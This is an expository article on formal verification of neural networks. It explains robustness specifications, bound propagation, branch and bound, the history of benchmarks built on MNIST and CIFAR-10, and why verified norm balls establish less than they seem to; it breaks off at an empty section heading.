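# Benchmarks and specifications in neural network verification research

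## What a verification query says

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove mathematically that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in a stated set. They treat the network as a function, N, that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns another list, such as a score for each possible label. A *verifier* is a program that takes a network and a *specification*, also called a property, and tries either to prove that the network meets the specification or to find an input that violates it. Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP).

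Testing alone cannot give such a guarantee. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels. Even if each pixel could take only two values, there would be 2^784 possible images, a number with 237 digits. A verifier therefore has to reason about whole sets of inputs at once.

### The query and its negation

A specification consists of an input condition φ, which picks out the inputs of interest, and an output condition ψ, which describes the acceptable outputs. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, write the query as follows:

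> for all x: if x meets φ, then N(x) meets ψ.

One bad input is enough to refute a claim of this kind, so verifiers work on the opposite statement:

> there is an x such that x meets φ and N(x) does not meet ψ.

An x of this sort is a *counterexample*. The two definite answers take their names from logic solvers. *Sat*, short for satisfiable, means that a counterexample exists and the property fails. *Unsat* means that none exists and the property holds. Newcomers often expect the reverse because "satisfiable" sounds like a good result. The competition's files follow the same convention. They describe the counterexample, so a property holds when nothing fits the description. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that users have to negate the property by hand, and a mistake in this step could change the question.

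A verifier may also fail to reach a definite answer. It returns *unknown* when its method finishes without one, and *timeout* when it exceeds its time limit. The time limit is part of the problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, define an *instance* as one network, one specification and one timeout, and a *benchmark* as a set of related instances. Neither unknown nor timeout is evidence about the network. Nor is a failed attack, meaning a search that tries many promising inputs and finds no counterexample. Brix and colleagues stress that such a search can establish sat but never unsat.

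### Local robustness

Most published results concern one property. Take an image x that the network labels correctly as t, and choose a small number ε (epsilon). The *norm ball* around x, in its usual "l-infinity" form, contains every image x′ in which no pixel differs from the same pixel of x by more than ε:

> max over i of |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε.

The network is *locally robust* at x if it gives the label t to every image in that ball. Since a classifier picks the label with the highest score, the output condition is

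> N(x′)ₜ > N(x′)ⱼ for every other label j.

With ten possible labels this makes nine inequalities. A counterexample has to break only one of them, so the negated query offers nine alternatives.

Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.1 lets each pixel move by a tenth of the full range. Each pixel may move independently of its neighbours, so the ball contains every faint pattern of noise as well as the changes in brightness that Albarghouthi (2021) uses to introduce the condition in the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*. Other definitions are also in use, such as that of Cordeiro and colleagues, who require the output scores to move by no more than a small amount δ. This differs from requiring the label to stay the same, because a tiny change in the scores can flip the label near a boundary between two labels, while a large change far from any boundary may not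 affect it.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Most modern verifiers handle networks built from *ReLUs*. A ReLU is a neuron that passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so relu(z) = max(0, z). Consider a network with two inputs, two ReLUs and one output:

> y = 1 − relu(x₁ − x₂) − relu(x₂ − x₁).

Let y be the correct label's score minus the only other label's score, so that local robustness means y > 0 throughout the ball. The ball's centre is (0.5, 0.5), where y = 1.

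At ε = 0.2, both inputs lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Their difference, in either order, lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 0.4. Subtracting the largest possible value of each from 1 gives y ≥ 0.2. Since y is always above zero, the property holds and the answer is unsat. This calculation is the simplest form of *bound propagation*, in which a verifier computes guaranteed lower and upper limits for each neuron, layer by layer, from the inputs to the output.

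At ε = 0.3 the same steps fail. The differences now range from −0.6 to 0.6, each ReLU can reach 0.6, and the lower limit on y is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. This limit does not show that y can fall to −0.2, because the calculation lets both ReLUs reach 0.6 together, although one is positive only when the other is zero. Albarghouthi attributes this kind of error to intervals recording the range of each quantity but not the relations between quantities. In the book's example, interval arithmetic on x + (−x), with x between 0 and 1, returns the range from −1 to 1 instead of 0.

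A verifier that stopped here would have to return "unknown", but it can instead split the problem into two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU outputs zero and the first outputs x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0.6, so y ≥ 0.4. The case x₂ ≥ x₁ is symmetric and gives the same bound. The two cases cover the whole ball, so the property holds.

At ε = 0.5 the ball is the full square from (0, 0) to (1, 1). At the corner (1, 0) the output is 1 − 1 − 0 = 0, which is not above zero. The corner is a counterexample and the answer is sat. (Had the specification asked for y ≥ 0, the property would have held, so even the choice between > and ≥ can decide an instance.)

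For this network, the interval method gives a lower limit of 1 − 4ε, while the true minimum is 1 − 2ε. The method therefore proves the property only for ε below 0.25, although the property holds for every ε below 0.5. Much of the research on verifiers is about closing such gaps with a manageable amount of computation.

### Bounding, splitting and what the answers are worth

At ε = 0.3, the verifier uses *branch and bound*. It computes a lower bound on y over the whole input region. If the bound is above zero, the region is proved. If not, the verifier splits the region, bounds y on each part separately, and keeps splitting the parts it hasn't proved. Meanwhile, it runs the network on individual inputs to look for counterexamples. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) showed that several earlier verification methods were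 special cases of this scheme.

The split on x₁ ≥ x₂ fixed the state of the ReLUs. A verifier could instead split the range of an input. This also works in the example, since intervals give y ≥ 0.1 when x₁ is confined to one side of 0.5. But an image has hundreds of inputs, and halving the range of one pixel usually achieves little. According to *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), splitting on ReLUs has proved far more efficient when the input has many dimensions.

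The other way to reduce the number of cases is to tighten the bound. When the input z of a ReLU can be either negative or positive, with limits l and u, the neuron is *unstable*, and its graph bends between those limits. A *linear relaxation* encloses the bent graph between straight lines, the upper one running from (l, 0) to (u, u). In the example at ε = 0.3, this line gives relu(z) ≤ (z + 0.6)/2. Adding the limits for z = x₁ − x₂ and z = x₂ − x₁ cancels the inputs and leaves 0.6, so y ≥ 0.4 without splitting. This works because the linear bounds keep the relation between the two values of z, which intervals discard. Such a bound is rarely exact in a larger network, because each unstable neuron adds some error, so practical tools combine methods. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) uses intervals, which take little computation, to identify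 unstable neurons, then applies the more computationally demanding linear bounds to those. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound.

A verifier is *sound* if it reports a property as proved only when the property holds. Interval bounds are sound even when they are loose, because the computed range always contains every output the network can produce. Branch and bound is sound whenever its bounding method is, as *Fast and Complete* (2020) observes. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that answered "unknown" to every query would also be sound. A verifier is *complete* if it settles every instance it supports, given enough time. Intervals alone are incomplete, as the example showed at ε = 0.3. Adding branching can make the method complete because a ReLU network has only finitely many combinations of ReLU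 states, and within each combination the network is a linear function, which a verifier can treat exactly.

These definitions assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. LeCates and Wu therefore claim that their tool is sound only up to rounding error, and add that leading verifiers have the same limitation. Rounding could change the answer for an instance such as the one at ε = 0.5, where the output is exactly on the boundary.

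### Why boxes and linear conditions come first

The l-infinity ball is a box, so each input has its own lower and upper limit, independent of the other inputs. Interval arithmetic needs these limits to start. A box also makes linear bounds easy to compute, because the verifier can minimise a weighted sum by taking the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. Over a region with slanted sides, it would have to solve an optimisation problem to find the minimum.

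An output condition is linear if it compares a weighted sum of the outputs with a constant. "Label 1 scores higher than label 2" is linear because it means y₁ − y₂ > 0. LeCates and Wu add such a condition to the network as an extra layer that computes y₁ − y₂ without introducing any approximation. Some requirements are nonlinear. Albarghouthi mentions a network that predicts the motion of a pendulum and should never predict a gain in energy. Energy depends on the square of the angular velocity, so a verifier built on linear bounds would have to approximate this condition as well as the network.

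The whole problem is hard even though boxes and linear conditions make each step quick to compute. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. In *Reluplex*, an early and influential verifier, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked with networks of 300 ReLUs, which have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. They also stated that the problem is *NP-complete*, which means that a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, here a counterexample, and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with this property.

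*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) confirmed the claim but repaired gaps in its proof. The original proof guessed an input and ran the network on it, without showing that a suitable input could be written in a reasonable number of digits. The repaired proof instead guesses the state of each ReLU, which leaves a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve efficiently. Verification is therefore tractable when the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, so the difficulty comes from the ReLU states.

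Simplifying the network in other ways helps little. Sälzer and Lange found that the problem stays hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends this result to any input region with some volume, including every box. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for networks only four neurons wide, as long as they can be deep.

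These results concern the worst case. Katz and colleagues reported that in practice they could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search, and in the small example above a single split fixed both ReLUs. Even so, no verifier is guaranteed to finish every instance within a set time, so each instance has a time limit.

### Where the specification comes from

So far we have assumed that the specification is given, which is often fair for ordinary software. Albarghouthi recalls that in 1949 Alan Turing proved a small program correct by showing that it always stops and returns the factorial of its input. Mathematicians had defined the factorial long before anyone wrote the program, so Turing had a definition to check it against.

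An image classifier has no such definition. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the example of a network that should recognise animals. To specify it fully, somebody would have to state mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a dog, and anyone able to do that would probably not need the network. Breaking the concept into parts does not help much. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers defining a pedestrian by legs, arms, a torso and a head, and finds that each of these is as hard to specify as the pedestrian. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that the inputs a network will meet in use also usually have no precise definition.

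Some controllers do have written requirements. The engineers of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, for example, supplied properties to verify. For perception, however, the lack of a specification is part of the reason for using a neural network. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes not needing an explicit specification as an advantage of the method, and notes that the intended behaviour is only implicit in the data and the training.

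An image classifier does come with a collection of labelled examples. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, give this as the reason the field concentrates on local robustness, which remains well defined even when describing the task itself is impractical or impossible. The dataset supplies an image and its label, so the researcher only has to choose ε.

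## How MNIST, CIFAR and small networks became the default

The first neural networks that researchers verified performed tasks other than image classification, and the first properties were unrelated to small perturbations. In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella's *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* used a network that predicts the position of an industrial robot arm's tip along one axis from the arm's six joint angles. The network had three hidden neurons (neurons between the inputs and the output). The property came from the task. All the training examples came from a safe zone between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, and the prediction should stay inside that zone whatever the joint angles.

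The network's typical error was only 0.024 metres, which would be considered very satisfactory in most applications, yet the verifier found angles for which the prediction went beyond even ±0.55 metres. The tightest range it could prove was ±0.575 metres. The proofs could also be very slow. Each hidden neuron applied the logistic function, a smooth S-shaped curve, which the verifier enclosed in a row of boxes. On one query, making the boxes a hundred times narrower raised the solver's running time from 0.13 seconds to about 27 hours.

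Pulina and Tacchella believed that nobody had formally verified this kind of learned system before. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) instead credits Zakrzewski, who in 2001 proposed a method for networks with one hidden layer. The networks stayed tiny. When Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex in 2017, they described the existing specialised tools as limited to cases such as a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

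### Adversarial examples supply a property

By then the field had a new motivation. In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues had reported that a slight change to an image, often too faint for a person to notice, could make a network misclassify it with high confidence. The altered image is called an *adversarial example*. According to Albarghouthi, robustness became the most studied property of neural networks because it is generic and because networks are notoriously fragile.

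Machine-learning researchers responded with training methods meant to make classifiers robust, and tested these defences by attacking them, but the results often did not last. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point to several defences that looked successful on publication and later fell to new attacks. A proof that a classifier gives the correct label to every image in a norm ball rules out any successful attack within that ball, including new ones. Verification researchers could therefore work on a question that a much larger community was already asking, about classifiers that this community had already trained, mostly on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories.

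The main test of Reluplex used a family of 45 networks for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, each with five inputs, rather than networks that process images. In the same year, the same group argued in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) that researchers can concentrate on properties "that are desirable for every network" instead of writing a specification by hand for each system. Robustness is one of these properties, since a tiny change in the input should not cause a large change in the output.

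They acknowledged two weaknesses of local robustness. A proof at one input does not cover unchecked inputs, and somebody has to choose a radius for each point, since a point near the boundary between two labels can reasonably tolerate less change than a point far from it. They also defined *global robustness*, which avoids these weaknesses by limiting how much the scores may differ between any two nearby inputs in a region. But checking it takes two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and the larger region leaves fewer of them fixed in one state. Their tool could handle several hundred neurons for local robustness but only a few dozen for global robustness.

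So, as a compromise for the time being, they recommended staying near one chosen input but limiting the change in the scores instead of requiring the same label. They tried this at five arbitrary inputs of one aircraft network. At one input, the tool took 5 seconds to refute the strictest limit and more than ten hours, on one machine, to prove the loosest. The later image papers discussed below mostly checked only whether the label stayed the same.

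### From mixed test sets to test images

Bunel and colleagues described their 2017 study as the first experimental comparison of verification methods. It contained no norm balls around test images. One of its three test sets was the aircraft family, with 188 properties. Another had 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. These properties concerned regions around training examples in which the prediction stays the same, but the inputs were six numbers describing the vehicles' paths.

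The third set, PCAMNIST, did use MNIST. The researchers compressed each digit to a short list of numbers, ten in the basic version, and trained networks to classify the digit as odd or even. The verification task was to determine whether any possible input could push the "odd" score above the "even" score by a large margin. They built the set so that they could vary one thing at a time (the number of inputs, the depth, the width or the margin) and see what made a problem hard. No method solved more than half of the problems.

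In a longer version two years later, Bunel and colleagues added an MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, taken from earlier work on robust training. They called local robustness in the l-infinity ball the "natural" property to verify for such a network. They noted that every combination of a test image and a radius ε is a valid property. MNIST has 10,000 test images and they used seven radii, so one network had 70,000 possible properties.

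The network was too large for them to study how different splitting rules behaved. Each linear program, the basic step of their method, took more than two seconds on it, so a one-hour limit allowed at most about 1,800 steps. They therefore made a smaller copy with 1,226 ReLUs, on which a step took 0.17 seconds. The researchers explained this choice, so we know that solver speed determined the smaller network's size.

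### The networks that later papers reused

Tjeng and colleagues took most of their classifiers from other groups and listed the source of each. Several came from Wong, Kolter and their co-workers, who had trained them to be robust within a stated l-infinity radius. One of these designs appears repeatedly, including in work by Bunel and colleagues. Its two *convolutional* layers, which slide small filters across the image, have 16 and 32 filters and are followed by a layer of 100 neurons. The network has 4,804 ReLUs on MNIST and 6,244 on the larger CIFAR-10 images.

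In *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019), Lu and Kumar reused the CIFAR-10 version under the name Wide and tested it alongside two related networks, Base and Deep. A year later, *Fast and Complete* reused all three networks, together with Lu and Kumar's images and radii. It also kept their division of the properties into easy, medium and hard, based on whether an earlier verifier had needed less than 800 seconds, up to 2,400 seconds, or longer. *Fast and Complete* lists 3,756 ReLUs for Deep, which appears to be an error, since the network's layer sizes add up to 6,756, the number in Lu and Kumar's table.

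Another major source was the collection of networks published with ERAN, a verification toolkit. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) lists 41 MNIST networks gathered from the verification literature, and at least 24 of them come from ERAN. Eighteen of those 24 use just two designs, each in nine versions that combine one of three activation functions with one of three kinds of training.

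The table compares these networks. An activation function is the rule a neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. *Sigmoid* is another name for the logistic function, and *tanh* is a similar S-shaped curve.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden layers | Neurons | Activation | Radius ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, 2010 | 6 joint angles | 3 neurons | 3 | logistic | none (all inputs) |
| Aircraft, 2017 | 5 sensor values | 6 × 50 neurons | 300 | ReLU | 0.018 in the robustness test |
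| Reduced convolutional | MNIST | 4 and 8 filters, 50 neurons | 1,226 | ReLU | 0.11 to 0.14 |
| ERAN 6×500 | MNIST | 6 × 500 neurons | 3,000 | ReLU, sigmoid or tanh | 0.1 or 0.3 in robust training |
| Small convolutional | MNIST | 16 and 32 filters, 100 neurons | 4,804 | ReLU | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Large convolutional | MNIST | 32, 32, 64 and 64 filters, 2 × 512 neurons | 48,064 | ReLU | 0.1 and 0.3 |
| Base | CIFAR-10 | 8 and 16 filters, 100 neurons | 3,172 | ReLU | supplied with each property |
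| Wide (small convolutional) | CIFAR-10 | 16 and 32 filters, 100 neurons | 6,244 | ReLU | 2/255, or supplied with each property |
| Deep | CIFAR-10 | 4 layers of 8 filters, 100 neurons | 6,756 | ReLU | supplied with each property |
| Residual | CIFAR-10 | 9 convolutional layers, 4,096 and 1,000 neurons | 107,496 | ReLU | 8/255 |

The radii for CIFAR-10 are fractions of 255 because image files usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. A radius of 2/255, or about 0.008, lets each colour value change by up to two steps.

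### Stated reasons and inferred ones

The papers partly support the view that researchers chose small networks and easy datasets because their tools could manage nothing else. Katz and colleagues said outright that they preferred a local property because the global one was infeasible to check, and Bunel and colleagues said they shrank a network because each step took too long.

Researchers also gave reasons for keeping to ReLUs. Katz and colleagues built their algorithm around the ReLU's two linear pieces, and noted that ReLUs were very widely used. Bunel and colleagues left out sigmoid and tanh networks because all the methods they compared relied on piecewise linearity, and because most networks in practical use were piecewise linear. The restriction lasted, and four of the eight leading verifiers that König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) tested in *Critically Assessing the State of the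 Art in Neural Network Verification* supported only ReLU activations.

Reusing networks also made results comparable. *Fast and Complete* describes its models and examples as the same set used for two leading verifiers. Tjeng and colleagues compared their results with the best earlier bound for each network, which was possible only because they had the same networks. They also took their radii from the networks, testing each classifier against the perturbations it was trained to resist. They did not claim that these were the right perturbations, and said that finding a set of changes that leaves an image looking the same was an important open problem.

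The choice of datasets is harder to document. Tjeng and colleagues state that they used MNIST and CIFAR-10 but don't say why. It is reasonable to infer that researchers chose these datasets because they were free, already labelled and small enough for the solvers. The image size must have helped, since even a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 input values, about four times as many as an MNIST image. But the networks that robust-training groups had published were also for these datasets, so a verification researcher who wanted to test a robust classifier in 2018 would probably have ended up with MNIST or CIFAR-10 even with a much faster solver.

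Once enough papers had made the same choices, later papers adopted them partly because they were common. König and colleagues say they focused on local robustness because many networks are public and many verifiers support the property off the shelf. They also argue that most other verification tasks can be translated into local robustness queries, so their findings should apply more broadly. They chose ε = 0.012 for their main analysis partly because it is close to values used in other papers. They took all 79 of their networks from the verification literature to make the set representative. This makes it a good sample of the networks researchers test, which may be quite different from the networks people deploy.

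### What König and colleagues found in the literature

The same paper, by König and colleagues, reviews how researchers had been evaluating their verifiers. It finds that a typical paper tests its method on a small number of benchmarks, which its authors often created solely to evaluate that method. The paper then compares the method with others, often without explaining why those were chosen. As a result, researchers had claimed state-of-the-art performance for several methods that nobody had compared directly. In work on local robustness, König and colleagues add, a "benchmark" most often means one classifier trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

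They do not count papers, so this is an expert judgement, not a measured rate. It is consistent with the reuse described above, because a group can borrow a familiar network and still choose its own images, radii, time limit and competitors, any of which can change which verifier comes out ahead. Reusing complete sets of properties, as in *Fast and Complete*, removes much of this freedom, but it also ties later work to whatever happened to be hard for one earlier verifier.

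### How far network sizes have moved

The largest verified networks grew quickly at first, from 3 neurons in 2010 to 300 in 2017 and then to the 107,496 ReLUs of the residual network that Tjeng and colleagues analysed. Their verifier reached the time limit on only 0.31% of images. But training had left this network with an average of only about 1,900 unstable ReLUs per image, and the verifier could treat the rest as fixed. The network also misclassified 73% of the unperturbed CIFAR-10 test images.

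A network's total number of neurons is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Tjeng and colleagues tested two MNIST networks that each had 4,804 ReLUs but were trained differently. One had an average of 121 unstable ReLUs and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the other had 546 and took 136 seconds. A network with 48,064 ReLUs took 46 seconds.

Since then, the most demanding benchmarks have moved to larger images. The 2022 competition included two classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, or its smaller version TinyImageNet, along with 13 networks for CIFAR and two for MNIST. Ordinary papers have moved much less. *Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) extended the 2017 algorithm to convolutional networks but tested it only on MNIST, with a classifier that was about 95% accurate. The solver analysed only the last part of the network. It searched a small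 ball around the features that the convolutional part had computed from one image of a handwritten 6, rather than a ball around the image itself. It proved that the label could not change within a radius of 0.2, and at 0.3 it found features that the network classified as a 5.

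## What a verified ball around a test image establishes

Suppose a verifier proves that an MNIST classifier gives the label 3 to every image within ε = 0.1 of one test image of a 3. The proof covers only the images in that ball. To pose the query, the researcher had to choose a centre (the test image), a norm (l-infinity) and a radius (0.1), and the value of the proof depends on all three.

### How much the balls cover

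*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) notes that a network's designer wants to know about every "relevant" ball. Nobody has a formal description of which balls are relevant, so researchers check the balls around a test set and treat the result as an estimate.

By volume, these balls cover almost nothing. An MNIST image is a point in a cube with 784 dimensions, one for each pixel. At ε = 0.1 each pixel can cover at most 0.2 of its full range, so one ball fills at most

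> 0.2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵⁴⁸

of the cube. The true figure is smaller still, because a black pixel can only get brighter and a white one can only get darker, which halves the range. Verifying all 10,000 test images would bring the total to at most 10⁻⁵⁴⁴.

Volume is an unfair measure of coverage, though, because almost every point in the cube looks like static, which no classifier needs to label correctly. Even at ε = 0.4, where a perturbation can turn some digits into others, a ball fills at most 10⁻⁷⁶ of the cube.

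*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) contains a disagreement about the same measure. The main text suggests that a classifier with errors in a larger volume of the input space should be easier to attack. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, argues in a separate subsection that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant. His example is a simple attack that moves each image one step in a predictable direction. The images this attack can produce occupy no volume, but for most undefended classifiers they very probably include an error.

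The balls around MNIST test images would almost certainly not contain a newly written digit. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen measured the l-infinity distance from every MNIST test image to the closest other image. The smallest distance was 0.33, and most were much larger, so even at ε = 0.3, no test image lies inside another test image's ball. This is evidence about new digits too, because the test images are themselves a sample of such digits.

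Generalizing from verified balls to new images is therefore a statistical inference. If a verifier proves that a network is robust around 90 of 100 randomly chosen test images, the network should also be robust around roughly 90% of new images from the same source. People draw the same kind of inference from test accuracy, and both inferences fail in the same way when the new images come from a different source.

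### Harmless changes outside the ball

Gilmer and colleagues point out that a person would hardly notice a one-pixel sideways shift of an image, but for most images it is a large change in any of the usual norms. In a handwritten digit, the shift can turn a black pixel white at the edge of a stroke. The l-infinity distance is then 1, the largest possible, so no ball with ε below 1 contains the shifted image. A small rotation has much the same effect. Researchers can write separate specifications for shifts and rotations, but a proof about a norm ball does not cover them.

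Gilmer and colleagues tested whether robustness inside the ball carries over to other changes. They used an MNIST classifier that Madry and colleagues had trained to withstand l-infinity changes of up to 0.3. Other researchers had repeatedly tried and failed to break it within that limit. Gilmer's team instead altered only the background, the pixels more than two steps away from any bright pixel. The digits stayed easy to read, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. A second attack, which required no knowledge of the network, drew a line across the image at a random angle and found an error after a median of six tries.

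These changes were large in every norm, so they don't contradict the classifier's robustness at 0.3. A larger radius wouldn't have helped, because a ball big enough to include the altered backgrounds would also include images of other digits.

Changing the norm does not solve the problem either. The l₂ norm measures the straight-line distance between two images, and the l₀ norm counts how many pixels differ. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows two altered versions of a photograph of a goldfinch. In one, a pineapple has replaced the bird. The other has random noise that a person cannot see. A classifier should change its answer for the first and keep it for the second, but both are equally far from the original in the l₂ norm, so any l₂ ball around the original that contains one also contains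 the other. Under l₀, the problem appears with very few changed pixels. In one of the paper's MNIST examples, changing 20 of the 784 pixels turns a 3 into a 5.

They also prove that this difficulty is general. Call a distance *aligned* with human judgement if every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with a different label. With such a distance and one labelled example of each digit, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by finding the nearest example, so constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. A fully satisfactory norm would require a definition of the task, which local robustness was meant to avoid needing.

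### Images inside the ball that people relabel

As the radius grows, the ball begins to include images that no longer show the original digit. At ε = 0.5, any pixel can move to 0.5, so every ball contains the uniformly grey image and no classifier can be robust at both a 3 and a 5.

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether people's labels change well before that point. They drew 100 random MNIST test images. For each one, a program tried small rotations, shifts and changes of size to find a suitable training image of a different digit. It then moved every pixel of the original towards that image as far as ε allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the evaluators chose the same new digit.

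| Images shown | Share with a changed label |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| ε = 0.3, by program | 21% |
| ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ε = 0.4, by program | 37% |
| ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

These shares are lower bounds on how many balls contain a different digit, because a better attempt at changing the digit might succeed where an earlier one failed.

The next step was to run a classifier that Zhang and colleagues had trained and proved to label at least 87% of the test set correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 images made by the program, it kept the original label 96% of the time, roughly as one would expect from the proof. But it agreed with the human evaluators on only 63% of these images, and on only 12% of those made by hand.

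Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is mathematically correct. The fault is in the specification, which requires the label 3 for images that people read as a 5. When a ball contains such an image, a proof of robustness also proves that the network misclassifies that image.

Training for robustness seems to make this kind of error more common. Among the program's images at ε = 0.3 whose label had changed, an undefended classifier agreed with people on 33%, while a classifier trained against attacks at that radius agreed on none. These two figures are rough because they come from only about 21 images. But the pattern was the same at 0.4, and classifiers trained for radii below 0.1 also did worse than undefended ones on the altered images.

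Such a classifier can still do well on the test set, which Tramèr and colleagues explain by the narrowness of the data. MNIST contains only centred, straightened digits, and some crude features predict their labels. For example, the number of pixels brighter than one half is a fairly good sign of an 8, even after changes of 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

These results show that 0.3 and 0.4 on MNIST can't be treated as harmless noise, though published comparisons have used both radii. They don't establish that 0.1 is safe for every image, because the study did not test people at smaller radii. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite experiments by other groups in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people and changes of 32/255 could blend one class into another. The usual radii of 2/255 and 8/255 are well below both, but some defences have aimed at 32/255.

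### Counterexamples that a person would accept

The same problem can affect a sat answer. If the counterexample to a 0 is an image that could reasonably be read as a 6, and the network answers 6, it arguably hasn't made a mistake. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) call this a false positive and try to measure how often it happens at small radii.

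The paper tests α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, on three MNIST networks at ε = 0.03 and 0.05 and on three CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 0.03. It approximates an expert's view with a panel of other classifiers, nine for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10, and accepts any label that about 30% of the panel chose. It reports false-positive rates of 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10, but these match only the first network in each group, at ε = 0.03. Adding up the counts for all the networks gives 5.7% and 3.4%.

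The panel was an imperfect stand-in. The researchers checked the counterexamples for the first MNIST network themselves. Of the 48 that the panel had called false positives, they judged 13 to be genuine errors, and of the 647 that it had called genuine, they judged 44 to be false positives. By their judgments, 79 of the 695 counterexamples were false positives, or 11.4% (the paper reports 12.86%, which does not match its counts).

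A further experiment suggests that this is only a small problem for the standard property at this radius. Afzal and colleagues relaxed the specification to allow any label that the panel had accepted for the original image, and ran the verifier again. If most of the false positives had been the only counterexamples available, many more images would have counted as robust, but the number of proved instances rose only from 294 to 307. The verifier still found counterexamples for 682 images, and the researchers judged 660 of them genuine. The network therefore made a clear mistake somewhere in the ball in about 95% of the cases that the standard property had refuted. The experiment used one small network, and the people judging the images had also designed the method, but the result is quite different from what Tramèr and colleagues found at ten times the radius.

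### A single radius can reverse a ranking

Researchers usually summarise many queries as *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves locally robust at a stated ε. This share cannot rise as ε grows, because a larger ball contains the smaller one, and a published figure gives the share at only one ε.

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) looked for each image's *critical ε*, the largest radius at which the verifier can prove that the label stays correct. They used a form of binary search over 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399, which moved to a larger radius after a proof and a smaller one after a counterexample. When a query ran out of time or memory, they recorded the largest radius with a proof, which may be lower than the true value.

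They applied this to 12 MNIST networks from the verification literature, all with ordinary training, using the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and leaving out any that a network misclassified. Two of the networks, called net and relu_4_1024, changed places depending on the radius:

| Share of training images proved robust | ε = 0.012 | ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| net | 100% | 49% |
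| relu_4_1024 | 93% | 66% |

König and colleagues chose the first radius for their main analysis. A reader who saw only that column would pick `net`, but `relu_4_1024` was the most robust of the 12 networks by median critical ε.

Results also depend on which images are tested. Bosman and colleagues ranked the images by critical ε for each network. On test images, the average correlation between two networks' rankings was only 0.39, where 1 means the same order. An image that is fragile for one network may be robust for another, so a small set of images can favour one network by chance. Selecting images by their difficulty for one verifier, as some benchmarks do, adds another bias.

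For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that critical ε follows a *log-normal* distribution, in which the logarithms form a bell curve. Bosman and colleagues hope that this will let researchers estimate a network's robustness from fewer images. That seems optimistic, because with around 100 images per network the test could easily miss moderate departures from the distribution. The critical ε values also mostly stopped fitting it for the two MNIST networks that they retrained with adversarial training (training on attacked images).

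The method is also slow. Each image took about 12 queries and three and a half hours of processor time, on networks that are small by current standards. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, no query succeeded for 30% of the test images, and adversarial training raised that share to between 51% and 62%. A compromise that takes less computation is to report certified accuracy at several radii, which would have been enough to reveal the reversal above.

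### The same network trained ten times

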